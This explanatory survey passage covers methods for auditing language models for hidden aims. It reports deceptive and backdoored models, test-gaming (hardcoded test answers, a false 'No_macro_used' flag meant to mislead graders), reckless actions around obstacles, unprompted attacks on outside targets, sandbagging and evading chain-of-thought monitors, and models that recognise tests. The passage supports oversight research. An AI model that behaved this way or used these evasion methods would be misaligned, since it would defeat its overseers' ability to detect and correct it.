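One way to test whether training has removed a behaviour is to train the model a little more and see how easily the behaviour comes back. Sheshadri and colleagues did this with models they had trained to lose dangerous knowledge of biology and hacking. They trained each model up to 20 times on the same two examples and measured how much of its lost test score it regained. On average, models regained 74.7% of the loss after standard methods and 59.9% after the same methods with latent attacks. A model that scored 60% originally and 30% after unlearning would therefore return to about 52% and 48%, respectively. Two examples aren't enough to teach a model a field, so most of the knowledge must still have been there. The researchers say their results support, but don't confirm, the idea that latent adversarial training removes the circuits behind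 a behaviour.

*Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to make suppression last by training models to recover from a bad start. The researchers saved misaligned answers, cut them off at random points, and rewarded the model for finishing them well. They compared this method with standard fine-tuning, using GPT-OSS-20B, a model with public weights. In one experiment, the model had learned to follow hints that pointed to wrong answers in multiple-choice questions. The percentages below are the share of questions that it got right without the hint but answered with the hinted option when the hint was there.

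| Stage | Standard fine-tuning | Training from bad starts |
|---|---|---|
| Right after suppression | 5.9 | 2.0 |
| After unrelated reasoning examples | 11.1 | 4.1 |
| After 2,000 examples of following hints | 35.5 | 21.8 |

The last row is hard to interpret, because 2,000 examples of following hints could teach a model the habit. The middle row seems to be better evidence that some of the habit was only hidden, because unrelated examples can't teach it. But the original model followed hints on 26.1% of questions before the researchers planted anything, so the rise from 5.9% to 11.1% may be a return towards that original rate.

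Training from bad starts had a larger advantage over standard fine-tuning in a model that insecure code had made broadly misaligned. After training on 18,000 more examples of insecure code, the model's misalignment rate was 14.8% if the behaviour had been suppressed with standard fine-tuning, but stayed below 2% if it had been suppressed by training from bad starts. On the smaller Qwen3-4B, however, standard fine-tuning suppressed hint-following more durably once the retraining reached 2,000 examples.

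Training from bad starts is in effect adversarial training against prefilling. The developer begins the model's answer with misaligned words and rewards the model for changing course, but an auditor who begins an answer with "My secret is:" relies on the model to continue. The auditor loses nothing if the training has removed the misaligned aim, but has a weaker tool for finding any of it that remains. He and colleagues measured how often the behaviour returned, not whether an auditor could have found what was left. A cautious developer could let auditors examine the model before and after such training.

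### Should the auditor's own detectors be robust?

Auditors also use models of their own, such as probes and classifiers, and robustness is plainly an advantage in these. A detector's output shouldn't change just because the model under audit has an unusual style, as the probes' output did when Baobab used double negatives.

A linear probe is one of the few tools whose robustness an auditor can calculate exactly. The smallest change to the activations that flips its verdict is the size of the score divided by the length of the weight vector. The same formula applies to Etmann and colleagues' linear classifier, where the change is to pixels. But Brau and colleagues point out that, for linear classifiers in general, the guaranteed distance is easy to compute and may be tiny. The guarantee also covers only small movements of the activations, and a new topic or a harmless habit can move them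 a long way.

Adversarial training can make a detector harder to fool. For *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?*, the research organisation FAR.AI adversarially trained classifiers with between 7 million and 1 billion parameters on tasks such as spotting spam and judging film reviews. The attacker could add ten tokens to the end of a text. When the attack searched for three times as long as in training, it fooled the smaller film-review classifiers about half the time and the larger ones less than 20% of the time. When trained only against random tokens, the larger ones also gained some protection against a search-based attack. The researchers suggest that these models may have learned a general rule, such as ignoring the last ten tokens if they look suspicious.

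An auditor wants a detector that ignores odd strings added to its input. But if the model under audit ignored them too, the auditor couldn't use such strings to draw out its hidden behaviour.

Developers can also undermine a good detector by training the suspect model against it. The detector may then raise fewer alarms because the model has stopped misbehaving, or because it now misbehaves in ways the detector misses. It is safer to keep at least one detector out of training and use it only for the audit. This isn't a complete defence, since researchers have shown that attackers can evade detectors that read a model's activations. Cryptographers have also proved, under standard assumptions, that whoever trains a model can plant a backdoor that no feasible amount of querying will reveal. An auditor who has reason to distrust the developer therefore needs both access to the model and evidence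 about how it was made, such as its training data and records.

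## What happened when auditors faced models trained to resist questioning?

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri and colleagues had an auditor investigate models trained to resist questioning. They varied how strongly the models resisted confessing and which tools the auditor had.

### How the researchers built 56 models with something to hide

All 56 models started as Llama 3.3 70B and play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4. Some of the 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in almost any conversation. Others appear only in particular contexts. For example, one model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treats everyone else normally.

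The researchers trained each behaviour into the models in two ways. The transcript models learned from 3,000 conversations in which the assistant shows the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The document models learned from 40,000 invented documents about tests in which people had noticed the behaviour in PRISM-4, so unlike the transcript models, they had also read descriptions of themselves.

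This made the document models much more forthcoming. In a post about the benchmark, Sheshadri and colleagues report that, before any training against confession, the document models confessed on about 51% of test prompts and the transcript models on about 9%. Even 9% is surprising, because the transcript models had seen only demonstrations of the behaviour.

The models then received one of two strengths of training against confession. The weaker version trained them to imitate the rewritten answers described earlier. The stronger version also penalised the original confession, reducing confession rates to about 1% for transcript models and 2% for document models. The two ways of planting behaviours and two strengths of training give four groups of 14 models, one for each behaviour.

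Those last two rates come from an early set of models with a fault nobody had planted. The researchers used a language model to scan 11,060 audit transcripts and found that in about a fifth of them, the audited model had continued past the end of its answer and written the user's next message. The cause was a mistake in the data for the stronger training, where 11.2% of the examples presented a user's message as the correct answer. The researchers fixed the data, retrained the affected models and repeated all the experiments. The scan was itself a small audit, and it found a real fault from the models' outputs alone.

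The investigator is the Claude Haiku agent described earlier, with its ten guesses. In every configuration it can chat with the model and set the model's system prompt, and in 12 of the 13 it also gets one extra tool. It audited every model 16 times in each configuration, for 896 audits per configuration.

### Which tools found the behaviour?

The table gives success rates over all 56 models for the configurations with a published overall figure.

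| Extra tool | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| None, chat only | 35.5 |
| Prefilling, user-persona sampling or text completion, one prompt at a time | 34.5–35.0 |
| Prefilling in batches | 51.6 |
| User-persona sampling in batches | 53.2 |
| Text completion in batches | 58.0 |
| Summaries from Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9 |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3 |

In text completion, the model continues raw text with no chat format. Neither this trick nor the other two helped the agent on their own. They helped only in batches, when a second language model wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts, ran them all and returned the results. The agent's token budget doesn't include what its tools return, so a batch tool also let it read much more of the target's writing. No configuration offered an equally large batch of ordinary chat prompts tailored to the agent's suspicions, so some of the gain may come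 from volume and variety.

The best tool, batched text completion, also led because of its results on the document models. It succeeded 86.6% of the time on those with weaker training and 82.6% on those with stronger training. Its overall average was 58.0%, and since all four groups are the same size, it must have averaged only about 31% on the transcript models. A model that has learned from documents about its own behaviour will readily write more of them. As with the chocolate model, an auditor can't assume that an ordinary model was trained on such documents, so the 58.0% probably overstates how well the tool would work in an ordinary case.

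The white-box tools were activation oracles, SAEs, the logit lens and two kinds of steering, which adds a chosen direction to the model's activations while it generates text. On the document models with the weaker training, the easiest group, these five tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the transcript models with the same training, they changed the rate by less than one percentage point. With the stronger training, they lowered the rate by 3.5 points on document models and 3.8 on transcript models.

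The drop is less informative than the rise. In each group, the chat-only figure rests on 224 audits of 14 models, so chance could produce a difference of three or four points. One of the five tools, honesty steering, also pulls the average down. It reduced success by 13.2 points across all models, which lowers the five-tool average by 2.6 points. If it did about as badly on the resistant models as elsewhere, the other four tools barely reduced success on them. On the easiest group, honesty steering was 11 points worse than chat alone, so the other four tools raised success there by about 11 points on average.

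Success rates varied more between groups of models than between most of the tools. The average across tools was 51.3% on the easiest group and 22.2% on the hardest, the transcript models with the stronger training. In the hardest group, the agent did worse with nine of the 12 extra tools than with chat alone, and none improved its success rate by more than 2.1 points.

The stronger training reduced the success of chat-only auditing less than that comparison suggests. The published averages imply that the chat-only agent succeeded about 37% of the time on models with the weaker training and 34% on those with the stronger, although the drop was probably steeper among transcript models. An auditor can detect flattery without a confession, because a model that flatters everyone will also flatter the auditor. Training a model to resist questioning hides a behaviour best when the behaviour rarely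 appears in ordinary conversation.

### Why did accurate tools often fail to help?

One planted behaviour is scepticism about laws that regulate AI, which appears when the conversation turns to specific legislation. The agent identified it in 1 of 16 audits of the document model with the weaker training when using chat alone, and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). The tool ran the model on 50 general questions and listed the model's most active features, including some for AI governance, regulation and criticism of governments. The agent then asked about AI policy until the model showed the bias.

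This is a good example of how interpretability can give an auditor a subject to ask about, but it isn't evidence that SAEs are the best way to find one. Activation oracles led to success in 14 of 16 audits of the same model, and batched prefilling and batched text completion each led to success in 15. The researchers had also tuned their tools on this model and 11 others, so the SAE might do worse on a model it hadn't been tuned for. All 12 had the weaker training against confession, which may partly explain why the white-box tools did better on models with that training.

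Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the investigator agent. They gave the tools' output directly to a language model, which had to guess the behaviour or judge whether the output was strong evidence for it. Tools that did well on these tests often failed to improve the agent's audits, a problem the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap.

In two thirds of the audits that offered a tool for text completion one prompt at a time, the agent never used it. When the agent had prefilling, it often started the model's answer with words the model would probably have chosen anyway, so nothing unusual came out.

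Other tools distracted the agent. Petri runs a fixed set of scenarios, mostly about opportunities for sabotage, and the agent could read summaries of the 50 most suspicious conversations. Compared with using chat alone, this raised the number of audits in which the agent identified a model that gives in to users who are wrong from 17 to 41 of 64, but lowered the number for a model that withholds information to protect animals from 60 to 37. With the summaries, the agent questioned the models about a third as often, and in half of these audits it used questions to follow up Petri's suspicions, such as self-preservation. Honesty steering caused a similar problem because the steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have.

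An auditor can also have good evidence and still not form the right hypothesis. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that returns the expected test answers. The SAE showed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which is closely related to this hidden behavior, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Petri's summaries showed another model growing more enthusiastic as a conversation continued, and the agent mistook this for sycophancy.

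Much of this gap comes from the investigator's limitations. It also appears with Petri and text completion, which are black-box tools, so it isn't specific to interpretability, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect it may narrow as agents become more capable. Using a small model as the investigator probably makes noisy tools look less useful than they would be to a better auditor. The lack of clean models could make them look more useful, because a false admission only wastes the agent's time when no model is clean, but could lead to a false accusation when some are.

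### Refusing to confess is not robustness to small changes

The adversarial inputs in the second stage included role-play, trick questions and prefilled confessions, but the training taught the models to withhold one fact about themselves. Nobody measured whether the models also became harder to jailbreak or to fool with small input changes. The low success rates on the most resistant models are therefore evidence that resistance to elicitation can hinder an audit, but they don't show whether the kind of robustness studied in image classifiers does.

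The benchmark is also a deliberately unfavourable case. The researchers included 1,000 demonstrations of the planted behaviour in the second stage so that the model would keep it while learning not to mention it. A developer who trains a model against adversarial prompts normally wants to remove the behaviour itself. Every audited model also had some training against confession, so the results compare weaker with stronger resistance and don't cover audits of models without such training.

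### Narrow training leaves traces that tools can read

The first Taboo models showed that the training which plants a secret can also make it unusually easy for white-box tools to read. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that this happens with several popular kinds of model organism. They ran 10,000 pieces of random web text through a model before and after fine-tuning and averaged the change in its activations at each of the first five token positions $j$:

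$$\bar{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{10{,}000}\sum_{n}\left(h^{\text{tuned}}_{j}(x_n) - h^{\text{original}}_{j}(x_n)\right)$$

Here $x_n$ is one of the texts and $h_j$ is the list of activations in a middle layer. When the researchers converted $\bar{\delta}_j$ into words, 20% to 80% of the top words at the most revealing position related to the fine-tuning data, even though the texts had nothing to do with the planted behaviour. If fine-tuning had changed the model only in relevant contexts, the difference should have revealed little. The researchers also added the difference back into a model with a planted preference for cats as it responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist, and the model brought cats into the joke.

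An agent based on GPT-5, given these readings and five questions to ask the original and fine-tuned models, identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of 33 model organisms. The best agent without the readings could ask 50 questions and identified it for 39%. This standard was fairly easy to meet, since naming cake baking as the topic was enough for a model with false beliefs about how to bake. The agent with the readings got most of the details right for 30% of the models, and the agent without them for 1%.

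The likely cause is overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, the model can lower its loss by representing cakes all the time. Minder and colleagues tested this in three models by restoring the original model's activations only along the direction $\bar{\delta}_j$. All three then became worse at predicting the fine-tuning data, and two became better at predicting ordinary web text. The third model's result was ambiguous because restoring activations in almost any direction disrupted it.

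Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left few or no such traces. Mixing the fine-tuning data with an equal amount of unrelated text also removed most of them, and the agent could then no longer reliably identify even the broad purpose. In some cases, however, the model learned the planted facts less well.

These results suggest that the gain from white-box tools on the easiest *AuditBench* models overestimates the gain in real audits. The benchmark's tools didn't compare each model with its original, so they couldn't use this difference directly. But if a model constantly tends to represent the planted subject, that could also show in its activations on unrelated questions, and the SAE found the features for AI regulation while the model was answering general questions. White-box tools barely helped with the transcript models, whose training data had as many ordinary conversations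 as demonstrations.

Comparing a model with its original may also help, even without reading activations. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compared an SAE-based method for finding differences between two models with one that has a language model describe the differences. The two methods performed about equally well, and the language model method usually found more abstract differences in behaviour.

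### Equally strong behaviours can be unequally readable

One model may be easier to audit than another because it shows its behaviour more often, and *AuditBench* doesn't control for this. The gap between 51.3% and 22.2% could therefore partly reflect how often the models show their behaviours, and nobody knows which group this favours. The comparison between tools is more reliable because each tool was tested on the same models.

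Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tried to remove this difference in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They gave small language models three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They used seven training recipes for each quirk and adjusted the training until the resulting models showed the quirk about equally often. This produced 61 models, including some repeats and versions built on a second base model.

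One recipe imitated how a flaw might arise by accident. The base model's normal training included direct preference optimization (DPO), a stage in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The researchers took the public data for this stage, changed some of the pairs to favour the quirk, and reran the whole stage. Activation oracles identified the quirk in these models only 10.8% of the time, compared with an average of 41.1% across all recipes. These models were also among the hardest to read through steering, although the logit lens was an exception for the Italian food quirk.

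Another 96 models learned a quirk by imitating answers from a teacher model that already had it. Oracles identified the quirk in 16.3% of the models whose teachers came from the seven recipes, but in only 5.6% of those whose teachers had learned from preference pairs. This may be because the students were trained only on answers in the teacher's normal style, not on the odd data that produced the quirk.

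Both results suggest that the usual ways of planting a flaw make white-box tools look better than they are. Minder and colleagues recommend mixing in unrelated data as a remedy, but this is less dependable than it first seemed. Szablewski and colleagues added an equal amount of unrelated data to some of their recipes. In eight comparisons, this made the oracles clearly less successful twice, clearly more successful twice, and made little difference in the other four. No ranking of the recipes held for all quirks, tools and base models. The finding from *AuditBench* that document models are easier to audit may therefore not carry over to other behaviours.

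These models had only about a billion parameters, their quirks were harmless, and nobody had trained them to hide anything. The researchers expect that a flaw acquired earlier would be even harder to detect, but they changed only one late stage of training.

### Do the tools add anything when a model won't explain itself?

A white-box tool can also look good because the auditor questioned the model badly. If better questions would have revealed the same fact, the tool has added nothing that black-box access couldn't provide. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, call this the elicitation confounder, and they express it as a limit on what a tool can add. Let $D$ be the model's answers to some test questions, $V$ its explanation of those answers, $W$ the output of a tool, and $Y$ the model's yes-or-no answer to a new question $X$. If the auditor makes the best possible use of all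 the information, then

$$0 \le \text{Acc}(D,V,W) - \text{Acc}(D,V) \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,I(Y;W\mid D,V,X)}$$

The middle part is the increase in the auditor's accuracy at predicting $Y$. $I$ measures how much the tool reveals about $Y$ beyond what the auditor already knows. If $I$ is 0.02 nats, accuracy can rise by at most $\sqrt{0.01} = 0.1$, or ten percentage points. If the explanation already reveals the rule behind the answers, $I$ is zero and no tool can raise accuracy.

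The zero on the left means extra information can't hurt an ideal auditor, who would ignore anything useless. The *AuditBench* agent sometimes did worse with a tool than without one, so it wasn't ideal in this sense.

To vary $V$, Zhong and colleagues trained 720 small models to make decisions such as whether to buy a car. Each model read ten facts but followed a hidden rule that used only one to four of them. Some models learned to explain their rule truthfully, some learned to give a false explanation that mentioned only irrelevant facts, and some learned no explanation. An auditor based on GPT-5.1 saw ten decisions and the output of at most one tool, and wrote down its guess at the rule. A second model used this guess to predict further decisions. The table shows the percentage it predicted correctly, give or take about two points.

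| What the auditor had besides ten decisions | No explanation learned | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| SAE features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

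A true explanation helped auditors more than any white-box tool. When the explanation was false or missing, gradients and a refinement of them called relevance patching added about three to five points. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs), the logit lens and circuit tracing did not reliably help.

The difference seems to arise because gradients show whether changing a fact would change the decision, while the logit lens mostly shows that the model represents the fact. A model has to represent the colour of a car to read the description, even if colour has no effect on its decision. In a set of 80 models, whether a fact belonged to the hidden rule accounted for 55.5% of the variation in relevance-patching scores but only 2.3% of the variation in logit-lens scores.

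SAEs and the logit lens also provided little benefit in *AuditBench*, which makes that result harder to attribute to a weak investigator. *AuditBench* didn't test gradients, so its white-box results may be too pessimistic. But gradients have an advantage in *Pando* because the auditor knows which decision to explain and the input comes in ten labelled parts, neither of which is true when searching for an unknown aim.

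### Damaged models and talkative ones

Xilin Wang, David Bau and Byron Wallace re-examined both of these collections for *How to train your model organism*, and their results suggest that crude training doesn't always make a flaw easier to read. A sample of the *Pando* models averaged only 85.7% of the original model's chat quality score. Their training had used one-word answers, and when asked to explain a decision, a model might give no reason at all. The researchers retrained 80 of them with preference pairs and the same rules. The logit lens tended to improve most on the models whose general knowledge and chat quality recovered most.

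Wang, Bau and Wallace found a similar pattern in 19 of the models that Szablewski and colleagues had built. The better a model did on a test of general knowledge, the more the logit lens revealed about its quirk, with a rank correlation of +0.76 (+1 would mean identical orderings). So although the traces that Minder and colleagues found can make a white-box tool look better than it is, damage to the model can make the logit lens look worse than it is. Such damage may partly explain the logit lens's poor result in *Pando*. Wang and colleagues stress that these are only correlations.

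They also audited the 163 biased medical models mentioned earlier, whose biases concern race, gender or age. The researchers had trained these models only on which answer to choose, not on their written reasoning. They measured verbalisation, which is how often a model that gave the biased answer openly used the bias in its reasoning. An auditor with only black-box access tended to succeed more when verbalisation was higher, with a rank correlation of 0.79. Part of this correlation may come from differences between the biases, because the auditor did much better on some than on others.

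*Pando*, which controlled the model's explanations, points the same way. True explanations raised the auditor's accuracy by 8.8 points, and false ones lowered it by 1.9 points. A black-box method will therefore look better on models that openly state their reasons than on a model that conceals them. *AuditBench* is a fairer test in this respect because its models were trained not to confess, but the black-box tools still had most of their success on models trained on documents describing their own secrets.

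## What has interpretability added to audits of released models?

Unlike the researchers who built *AuditBench*, auditors of a model about to be released don't know in advance what it is hiding, if anything. If an interpretability tool suggests that the model is hiding something, they need another method to check. Anthropic used interpretability in this way on two of its 2026 models, Claude Opus 4.6 and the more capable Claude Mythos Preview, which it released only to selected customers.

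Both audits used natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which turn activations into text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) explains how the method works and what it contributed.

### How to turn an activation into text and back

An NLA consists of two language models, which both start as copies of the model under audit. The verbalizer takes one activation vector $h$, from one layer at one token, and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor reads only this description and produces an estimate $\hat{h}$ of the vector. Training rewards the verbalizer when the error between $h$ and $\hat{h}$ is small, and adjusts the reconstructor to reduce that error. An NLA's main training doesn't need questions whose answers researchers already know, which activation oracles partly learn from.

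The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\hat{h}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\bar{h}\|^2}$$

Here $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. If guessing $\bar{h}$ every time gives an average squared error of 0.5 and the NLA's error is 0.15, the FVE is 0.7. The NLAs in the study reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8, so they lost 20% to 40% of the variation.

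Descriptions can score well on this measure without being true or even readable. Untrained verbalizers wrote nonsense because they had never received an activation as input, so the researchers first trained both models on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 had written of the text leading up to each activation. To test whether the two models had later developed a private code, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information must be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

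The descriptions contain many false statements. One description, of an activation from a couplet about a carrot, included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the text. Claims about a text's general theme were right more often than claims about specific details, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were right more often than those that didn't. But the researchers could establish this only for claims about the input, which they could check against the text. They had no equivalent check for claims about what the model believes.

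### Did NLAs reveal the chocolate model's objective?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested NLAs on the chocolate model, where the correct answer was known. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to discover that the model knew about errors in reward models and was exploiting them. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a shorter account of the study, reports that without access to the training data, agents with an NLA succeeded in 12% to 15% of audits, while agents without one succeeded in less than 3%, even when they had other interpretability tools.

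The researchers trained the SAE only on generic text, unlike in the original audit, and did the same with the NLA. In a typical successful audit, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, used the NLA to describe the model's activations, and found a description of this as a known reward-model bias.

It is less clear that this information came from the activations. The NLA's verbalizer started as a copy of the chocolate model, so its weights contained whatever that model had learned from the invented documents. Its output may have drawn on that knowledge as well as on the activation. An auditor can use the information either way. The activation did matter to some degree, because the output of an NLA trained on a later layer mentioned individual habits but not reward models. However, the researchers chose the successful layer because earlier work had found a reward-model feature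 there. An auditor without that finding might have to train NLAs on several layers.

NLAs also raised success rates when the agent could search all the training data. They added nothing when it could search only the part that contained the invented documents, because a search for "reward model" found those documents almost immediately. NLAs mainly helped the agent see what the odd habits had in common, and did not help it find significantly more of them.

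### What did auditors find in Claude Opus 4.6?

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the user mentioned vodka and the model replied in Russian. The NLA descriptions had already referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when the auditors changed it to "champagne". In the five such transcripts they examined, each with a different language, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned the language the model was about to use and almost never any other foreign language. The auditors guessed that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer still in the original language, and they later found such examples in the training data.

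This finding is well supported because the check didn't depend on NLAs. Retraining the model without those examples would further test whether they caused the problem.

The auditors also investigated a possible case of dishonesty. They gave the model an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and a tool they had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. NLA descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool and then relied on its own result. The auditors checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each SAE feature contributed to an output. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model read the problem and later outweighed the feature for the tool's answer.

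The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The auditors took this to mean the model had registered the discrepancy but hadn't planned to deceive anyone. The attribution graph supports their account of where 491 came from, but doesn't test whether the model planned to deceive anyone.

Researchers can test whether a description captures something that affects behaviour by editing it. In a toy experiment, the user asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, although the NLA descriptions did. The researchers took a description $z$ and changed "reward" to "penalty" to get $z'$. They ran both through the reconstructor $R$ and added the difference to the model's activation at one token of the system prompt:

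$$\Delta = R(z') - R(z), \qquad h \;\rightarrow\; h + \alpha\,\|h\|\,\frac{\Delta}{\|\Delta\|}$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. After the edit, the model gave odd numbers more often, and the effect was larger than that of a random vector. Since the edit changed only whether even numbers earned a reward or a penalty, it can't have worked simply by making the model repeat a new word. However, the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt and apparently didn't replicate through Anthropic's public service.

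### Did the model recognise that it was being tested?

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, good test results are weak evidence of how it will behave in use. Auditors can search a model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

In one of Anthropic's tests, the model learns that an engineer called Kyle is about to replace it and is having an affair. Auditors then see whether it blackmails him. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 did not blackmail him, and its written reasoning showed no suspicion that the scenario was staged. But an NLA description of its activations included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

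NLAs are too slow to run on every token of a long transcript, so the researchers sampled 50 random tokens from each. They flagged a transcript if another model judged that any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. This flagged 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive actions during coding, 26% from SWE-bench Verified, a common set of coding problems, and less than 1% of ordinary conversations on Claude's website. It also flagged 2 of 50 internal coding transcripts, both about designing evaluations. Ten of the 16 evaluations had rates above 5%, and in seven of those ten the model never wrote that it suspected a test.

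The method flagged less than 1% of ordinary conversations, even though one description in 50 is enough to flag a transcript. When two researchers judged 186 descriptions by hand, they agreed with the automatic judge on 97%. If the other 3% were all false alarms, and false alarms occurred independently at that rate in ordinary conversations, the method would flag $1-0.97^{50} = 78\%$ of those conversations. False alarms must therefore be much rarer in ordinary conversations.

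The method can also miss evaluation awareness. On the blackmail test, it flagged fewer transcripts than a search of the written reasoning, apparently because the randomly sampled tokens often fell outside the short passage where the model mentioned a test. The percentages are therefore useful for comparing evaluations, but they don't estimate how often the model believed it was being evaluated.

Nobody can observe that belief directly, so the researchers changed things that ought to affect it. They had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic, for example by turning a multiple-choice chemistry question into a message from someone who had just run the experiment. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all 11, although several of the differences could be due to chance. Adding a direction associated with being tested to the model's activations raised measured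 awareness on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting the direction lowered it.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that NLAs can detect unspoken evaluation awareness. Part of the result may instead come from the verbalizer, which started as a copy of Opus 4.6 and may itself recognise a benchmark from an activation that represents only a question's subject and format. For example, the judge counted the phrase "GPQA-style question" as awareness, but the verbalizer could have supplied the name GPQA, which refers to a set of difficult science questions. More realistic prompts would lower measured awareness even if only the verbalizer recognised the benchmark. The researchers argue that a single activation gives the verbalizer little to infer from, but they call this speculation.

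Auditors could more simply ask the model afterwards whether it had been in a test, but the researchers point out that it might work out the answer only when asked, or it might lie.

### Suppressing the signs of a test

A model may recognise a test without behaving any differently. Auditors can check whether recognition affects behaviour by suppressing it and repeating the test. They first run the model on a prompt that says it is being tested and on a matched prompt that doesn't. Subtracting the second set of activations from the first gives a direction associated with being tested at each layer. When they repeat the test, they subtract a small amount of that direction from the model's activations. In the Opus 4.6 audit, the amount was at most a tenth of the typical length of an activation, which generally left the model coherent.

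If a model misbehaves more after steering intended to stop it recognising a test, its earlier good behaviour may have depended on that recognition. But steering can also disrupt something else, such as the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, so auditors need to investigate the cause of the increase.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) reports that steering Mythos Preview modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour, particularly cooperation with harmful system prompts and with misuse. Steering had limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation, which would be more worrying signs of a hidden aim.

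Anthropic treats this as some evidence against Mythos Preview misbehaving only when a situation seems real, but acknowledges that it has no direct evidence that steering would reliably detect a model that did. Its auditors did not use steering in their most realistic tests, which gave the model real tools on isolated computers and sometimes copies of Anthropic's own code.

### How much did the verdict on Mythos Preview depend on interpretability?

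Anthropic concluded with "moderate confidence" that Mythos Preview had no unknown tendencies that would increase the risk from misalignment. It rated the overall risk as very low, but higher than for earlier models. Most of the evidence was behavioural. Anthropic relied heavily on records of employees using the model for real work, where a model can't behave well merely because it has recognised a test. It also argued that the model was too bad at keeping secrets to hide a consistent aim throughout the assessment. For example, no recent Claude model could reliably keep a password secret when an investigator tried to extract it over a long conversation.

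Behavioural evidence from audits, user reports and monitoring also revealed the main problem, which was that Mythos Preview occasionally ignored instructions or took reckless measures to get around technical obstacles. Monitoring also found that, in fewer than 0.0002% of responses, the model was dishonest about such actions or made them harder to notice.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a case of dishonesty during the model's training in which interpretability suggested a motive. The task forbade macros, which are short commands that stand for longer pieces of code. The model used one anyway and added a variable called "No_macro_used" with the value "True". NLA descriptions characterized this as an attempt to mislead whoever graded the task, although the model never mentioned a grader in its written output. Anyone who reads the code can verify that the variable's value is wrong, but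 the evidence for the motive comes from the NLA.

Anthropic also tried its audit process on a model it had deliberately trained to put bugs in code. The model did this only after working in several separate sessions with the same external memory file. The audit did not detect the sabotage, even though the model had not been trained to hide it or avoid mentioning it. Anthropic's separate monitoring systems detected both the sabotage and the training data that had taught the model to do it.

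Anthropic says its audits succeeded in all its earlier exercises of this kind, but only the chocolate model had extensive training to make its flaw hard to discover. Anthropic accepts that an audit may miss behaviour that doesn't occur in the situations auditors try. Better tools for reading activations may not solve this, because a model's activations may show no sign of sabotage until the model is in a situation where it would sabotage something.

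### Why is written reasoning becoming less useful?

Many recent models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and developers use other models to monitor it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the new model's written reasoning is substantially less informative about misbehaviour than that of earlier models. Auditors have more need to read a model's activations when its written reasoning doesn't always reveal what it is planning.

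Astra has more control over what it writes and can do harder tasks without writing any reasoning. In one OpenAI evaluation, telling Astra about a monitor could make it write disproportionately little, which sometimes let it escape detection. When OpenAI told it to underperform on purpose, it could do so without triggering monitors designed to catch this.

A monitor that sees only the model's actions can catch many destructive ones, but it has trouble telling deliberate underperformance from inability, as the blue team did in the sandbagging games. Giving it the model's reasoning as well doesn't fully compensate. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the card's finding of "significantly lower full-context monitorability" for Astra than for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

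These results mostly show what Astra can do when someone tells it to evade monitoring. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, found no case of Astra sabotaging AI safety research unprompted. But evaluation awareness makes good results like this harder to interpret. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Astra wrote about being tested in 41.1% of samples at one level of reasoning effort and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

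Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. AISI simulated cybersecurity tasks in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 samples when the instructions didn't specify whether the internet was off limits, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. It often considered that the environment might be simulated. The test would overstate the danger if Astra attacked only when it believed the targets were fake. AISI is running further experiments to find out whether that was the case.

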